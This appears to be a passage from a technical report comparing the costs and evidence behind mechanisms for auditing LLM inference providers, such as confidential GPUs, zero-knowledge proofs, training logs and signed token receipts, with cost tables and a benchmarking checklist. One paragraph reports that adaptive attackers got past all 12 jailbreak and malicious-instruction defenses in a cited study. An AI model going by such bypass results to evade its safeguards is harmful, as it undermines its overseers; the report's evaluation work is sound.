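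Confidential mode reduces throughput by 1–3%, which would add $420–1,300 a day to the provider's costs, but only if answers are long. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes three records of real traffic in which the median answer had 8 to 41 tokens and 99% of answers had fewer than 900. With 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% of its throughput in confidential mode, so a provider with that kind of traffic would need about 17% more GPUs. The records include Azure traffic from 2024, and reasoning models now write much longer outputs, so each provider has to check the answer lengths in its own traffic.

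IMMACULATE's 3,000 daily proofs would take 12–27% as much computing time as producing all the answers. The proofs run on CPUs, but a suitable machine would cost almost the assumed hourly price of a GPU. Guo and colleagues run the proofs with 32-bit numbers, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 280 GB of memory. Holori's *c3-standard-4* lists a Google machine with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory at about 20 cents an hour. At the same rate, a machine with 352 GB would cost $4.44 an hour, and Google Cloud's fee for Intel's confidential mode raises that to $4.89.

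For a model like Llama 3 70B, a proof takes 400 times as long as the answer, so an answer that takes three seconds needs a 20-minute proof. If each proof occupies one such machine, 3,000 proofs take 1,000 machine-hours and cost $4,890, or 12% of the serving cost.

The provider can save money by waiting for spare capacity, which cloud companies sell at low "spot" prices to customers who accept that they may lose the machine at short notice. At the spot rates that Holori and Google list, the same machine costs about 85 cents an hour. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* lists a C4 machine with 96 processors at $2.85 an hour, before any confidential fee. At these prices, the daily proofs would cost $850–2,850, or 2–7% of the serving cost.

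AFTUNE's smallest published record is 0.84 MB per request, which would add up to 8.4 TB a day at 10 million daily requests. flagbase.dev's *Amazon S3 Pricing* lists storage at 2.1–2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping each day's records for a month would cost only about $190.

But the requests in that test must have been very short, apparently only 35–50 tokens. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B outputs 8,192 bytes per token, so 0.84 MB holds one layer's output for about 100 tokens. Jin and colleagues saved the output at every sixteenth layer, or two or three places in a 32-layer model, which divides that token count by two or three.

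A request with 3,000 tokens would produce 50–75 MB of data to store, so 10 million such requests a day would produce 500–750 TB. Keeping each day's data for a month would cost $10,600–15,900 a day, or 25–38% of the serving cost. If clients had to request an audit within a day, storage would cost about $370–550 a day.

TokenProv costs much less. Even if every request involved eight calls, a month's storage and the processor time would together cost about $55 a day. Rerunning 3,000 answers from an open model would take less than an hour of GPU time and cost about $4.

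Zero-knowledge proofs of every answer would cost $580,000 to $1 million a day, assuming FlashProve's lower estimated ratio of 14–24 for long answers. Proving only 3,000 answers would cost $175–300, less than IMMACULATE's proofs would cost, because FlashProve runs on GPUs and takes far less time per answer. However, FlashProve checks whole answers only loosely.

### How the ranking changes with size

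The next table gives each mechanism's cost as a share of the cost of serving, at the same prices. The figure for confidential hardware includes the $350,000 a year estimated earlier for reviewing new software releases. AFTUNE's records are kept for a month, and IMMACULATE's for a day because its auditor asks for a proof as soon as an answer arrives.

| Mechanism | 1 million requests a day | 10 million | 1 billion |
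|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 3,000 open-model answers | Up to 0.1% | 0.01% | Under 0.001% |
| TokenProv, signed receipts | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| FlashProve on 3,000 answers | 4–7% | 0.4–0.7% | Under 0.01% |
| IMMACULATE, 3,000 proofs | 21–118% | 2–12% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Confidential B200s, long answers | 24–26% | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| AFTUNE on every answer | 30–40% | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| FlashProve on every answer | 1,400–2,400% | 1,400–2,400% | 1,400–2,400% |

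At a billion requests a day, IMMACULATE costs less than confidential hardware because the number of proofs stays the same, while the GPU time lost to confidential hardware grows with traffic. At 10 million, which one costs less depends on whether the provider uses spot machines. At a million, both can cost more than a fifth of the serving bill. IMMACULATE's cost at that volume is for computing, which a provider can reduce by accepting fewer audits and a weaker guarantee. Most of the cost of confidential hardware is for staff time, which providers that use the same software could share.

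IMMACULATE's row is the least certain. Guo and colleagues define their ratio of 400–900 only as a proof's running time divided by that of GPU inference. A busy GPU answers many requests at once, so each request uses a small part of the GPU's time. If they timed requests one by one, the proofs would cost many times more than the table shows.

The two cheapest mechanisms are also limited, since one needs public weights and the other takes the provider's word for the token count.

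### Fine-tuning with AFTUNE or on confidential GPUs

Jin and colleagues argue that training large models entirely inside confidential hardware is impractical because the hardware has too little memory and runs too slowly. Their measurements are good evidence for this in CPU enclaves. They mention that confidential GPUs are emerging but did not test any.

Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model, about three times the size of the largest in the AFTUNE tests, on eight confidential B200s. Each training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer, and a mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. AFTUNE's recording added 11–36% for language models. That percentage falls as models grow, so the two methods might slow a 41-billion-parameter model by similar amounts.

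Memory isn't a serious obstacle either. Full training with AdamW typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so eight B200s with 183 GB each could hold a model of up to about 90 billion parameters, before accounting for the memory activations need.

AFTUNE's test jobs probably ran on one GPU each, since the 14-billion-parameter model did not fit in memory with AdamW. Confidential computing should slow such a job by less than 10%, because a single GPU has no encrypted links to other GPUs. Researchers could now test this on the RTX PRO 6000, the GPU model that Jin and colleagues used. Google offers it in confidential machines as a preview, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026).

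Recording a training run adds much more in storage costs than in GPU costs. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 300,000 examples costs about $13 on one GPU at $5 an hour. Recording adds less than $3 in GPU time but leaves 21 TB of data. At Amazon's standard rate, storing that data would cost more than the training after a single day, and about $1,480 after three months. *Amazon Web Services pricing* (2026) lists an archive rate of 0.4 cents per gigabyte a month, which would reduce the three-month cost to about $260, still 20 times the cost of the training.

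A provider that could reproduce the run exactly would therefore do better to keep only the hashes and rerun the $13 job for an audit. A confidential GPU removes the need for that storage.

Fine-tuning on a single host with recent Nvidia GPUs is thus practical in confidential hardware, contrary to the argument for AFTUNE. AFTUNE could still be useful on chips with no confidential mode, although Jin and colleagues tested it only on Nvidia GPUs.

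Training across several machines may favour AFTUNE too. If two hosts train the 41-billion-parameter model together and combine their gradients after each step, each GPU has to send and receive about 10 GB per step. In confidential mode the data would have to pass through the CPU at 3.5–10 GB per second, and Asad and Grunseid found that more CPU threads did not help. If the GPU had to sit idle during the copying, moving the gradients out and back would take two to six seconds. The total slowdown would then be about 28–55%, more than AFTUNE's recording added in most tests. This is a rough estimate, and there are no published results for either method on several machines.

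Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced single-GPU confidential H100 machines in three zones. A provider that rented these could not train a model too large for one H100.

### What an overhead claim needs

Security researchers have long had trouble measuring the overhead of security. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) lists 22 common faults in performance tests and checks 50 papers on computer defenses for them. The papers averaged five faults each and only one had none, though the study found no sign of deliberate cheating. Agrawal and colleagues later made a similar checklist for language-model services. The two checklists and the cases compared here suggest nine tests for a claim that auditing is affordable.

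The comparison should measure overhead against a fast, well-tuned service. Van der Kouwe and colleagues point out that overhead is often less visible against a slow service. TokenProv's 60 milliseconds looked tiny partly because its requests took 19 seconds. Poor tuning can also exaggerate overhead, as it did when standard software lost 30–40% of its throughput in confidential mode. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated* (2026) cites a study of vLLM and SGLang in which matching a single setting removed part of the reported gap between them.

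The server also has to be busy. A server using 10% of its processor can do a lot of extra security work with its spare capacity. That work reduces throughput only when other clients need the capacity. AFTUNE's 4–15% delay for single requests therefore doesn't measure how many fewer clients a full server could handle. The traffic should also resemble real use, but only three of the 12 serving systems that Agrawal and colleagues assessed had been tested on a varied workload.

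Average response times can hide long waits for some requests. AFTUNE stops the GPU while it hashes training data. If it did the same while serving, creating one client's record could delay everyone in the batch, so researchers should report response times for the slowest 1% or 5% of requests. They should also test with the number format that providers use, since AFTUNE's serving test used bfloat16 but its answer checks need float32.

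Most of the tests leave out caching. Asad and Grunseid used random text, which offers little to reuse, and TokenProv's speed tests ran with caching between calls switched off. This omission could matter a lot for confidential hardware, because providers may move cached data to CPU memory when the GPU is full, and confidential mode makes copying it back about 5–15 times slower. Asad and Grunseid advise against storing cached data in CPU memory.

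Researchers also need to report the cost of audits, storage and work across several machines. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found that half of the 2015 papers in their sample measured only running time. Jin and colleagues did better by publishing the storage and checking times used in the calculations above.

Tests of whether a provider can cheat should give the attacker full knowledge of the defense. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and malicious instructions, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defense got past all 12, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Zhou and colleagues consider this kind of test inapplicable to model equality testing and CoIn, but other researchers later designed tactics that defeated both.

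Finally, someone without a stake in the result should repeat the measurements, because a provider could justify or reject the same chip by choosing which published figure to use. Reported performance losses for H100s in confidential mode range from under 7% for most requests, in a study cited by Zhou and colleagues, to about 20%, in one cited by Guo and colleagues.

The table marks how far the published tests of four systems meet these standards.

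| Test | AFTUNE | IMMACULATE | Confidential B200s | TokenProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, tuned baseline | Not shown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic load and batching | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Slowest requests | No | No | No | Partly |
| Production number format | For training only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caching | No | Not shown | No | No |
| Several machines | No | No | No | No |
| Audit and storage costs | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
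| Adaptive cheating | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Independent replication | No | No | Partly | No |

Several of the "partly" marks need explaining. Guo and colleagues analysed how a provider might try to cheat IMMACULATE but did not test these attacks experimentally. TokenProv's attackers adapted to each rejection but never inflated the token count of a real call. Nvidia has reported similarly low losses for confidential mode on its B300 chips, but it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells them. Asad and Grunseid deliberately left security out of their study, so their results show the protection's overhead but not whether it works.

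Jin and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and TokenProv's developers have all published their code, so outsiders could repeat much of this work. Tests that need a commercial provider are the hardest to arrange. Zhou and colleagues assessed 14 hardware, cryptographic and verification mechanisms. Only model equality testing, which needs no cooperation from the provider, had been tried on a production service. With clients' permission, a provider could replay a day of its traffic on spare machines, with and without an audit mechanism. That would cover real prompts, caching and busy periods without putting the live service at risk.
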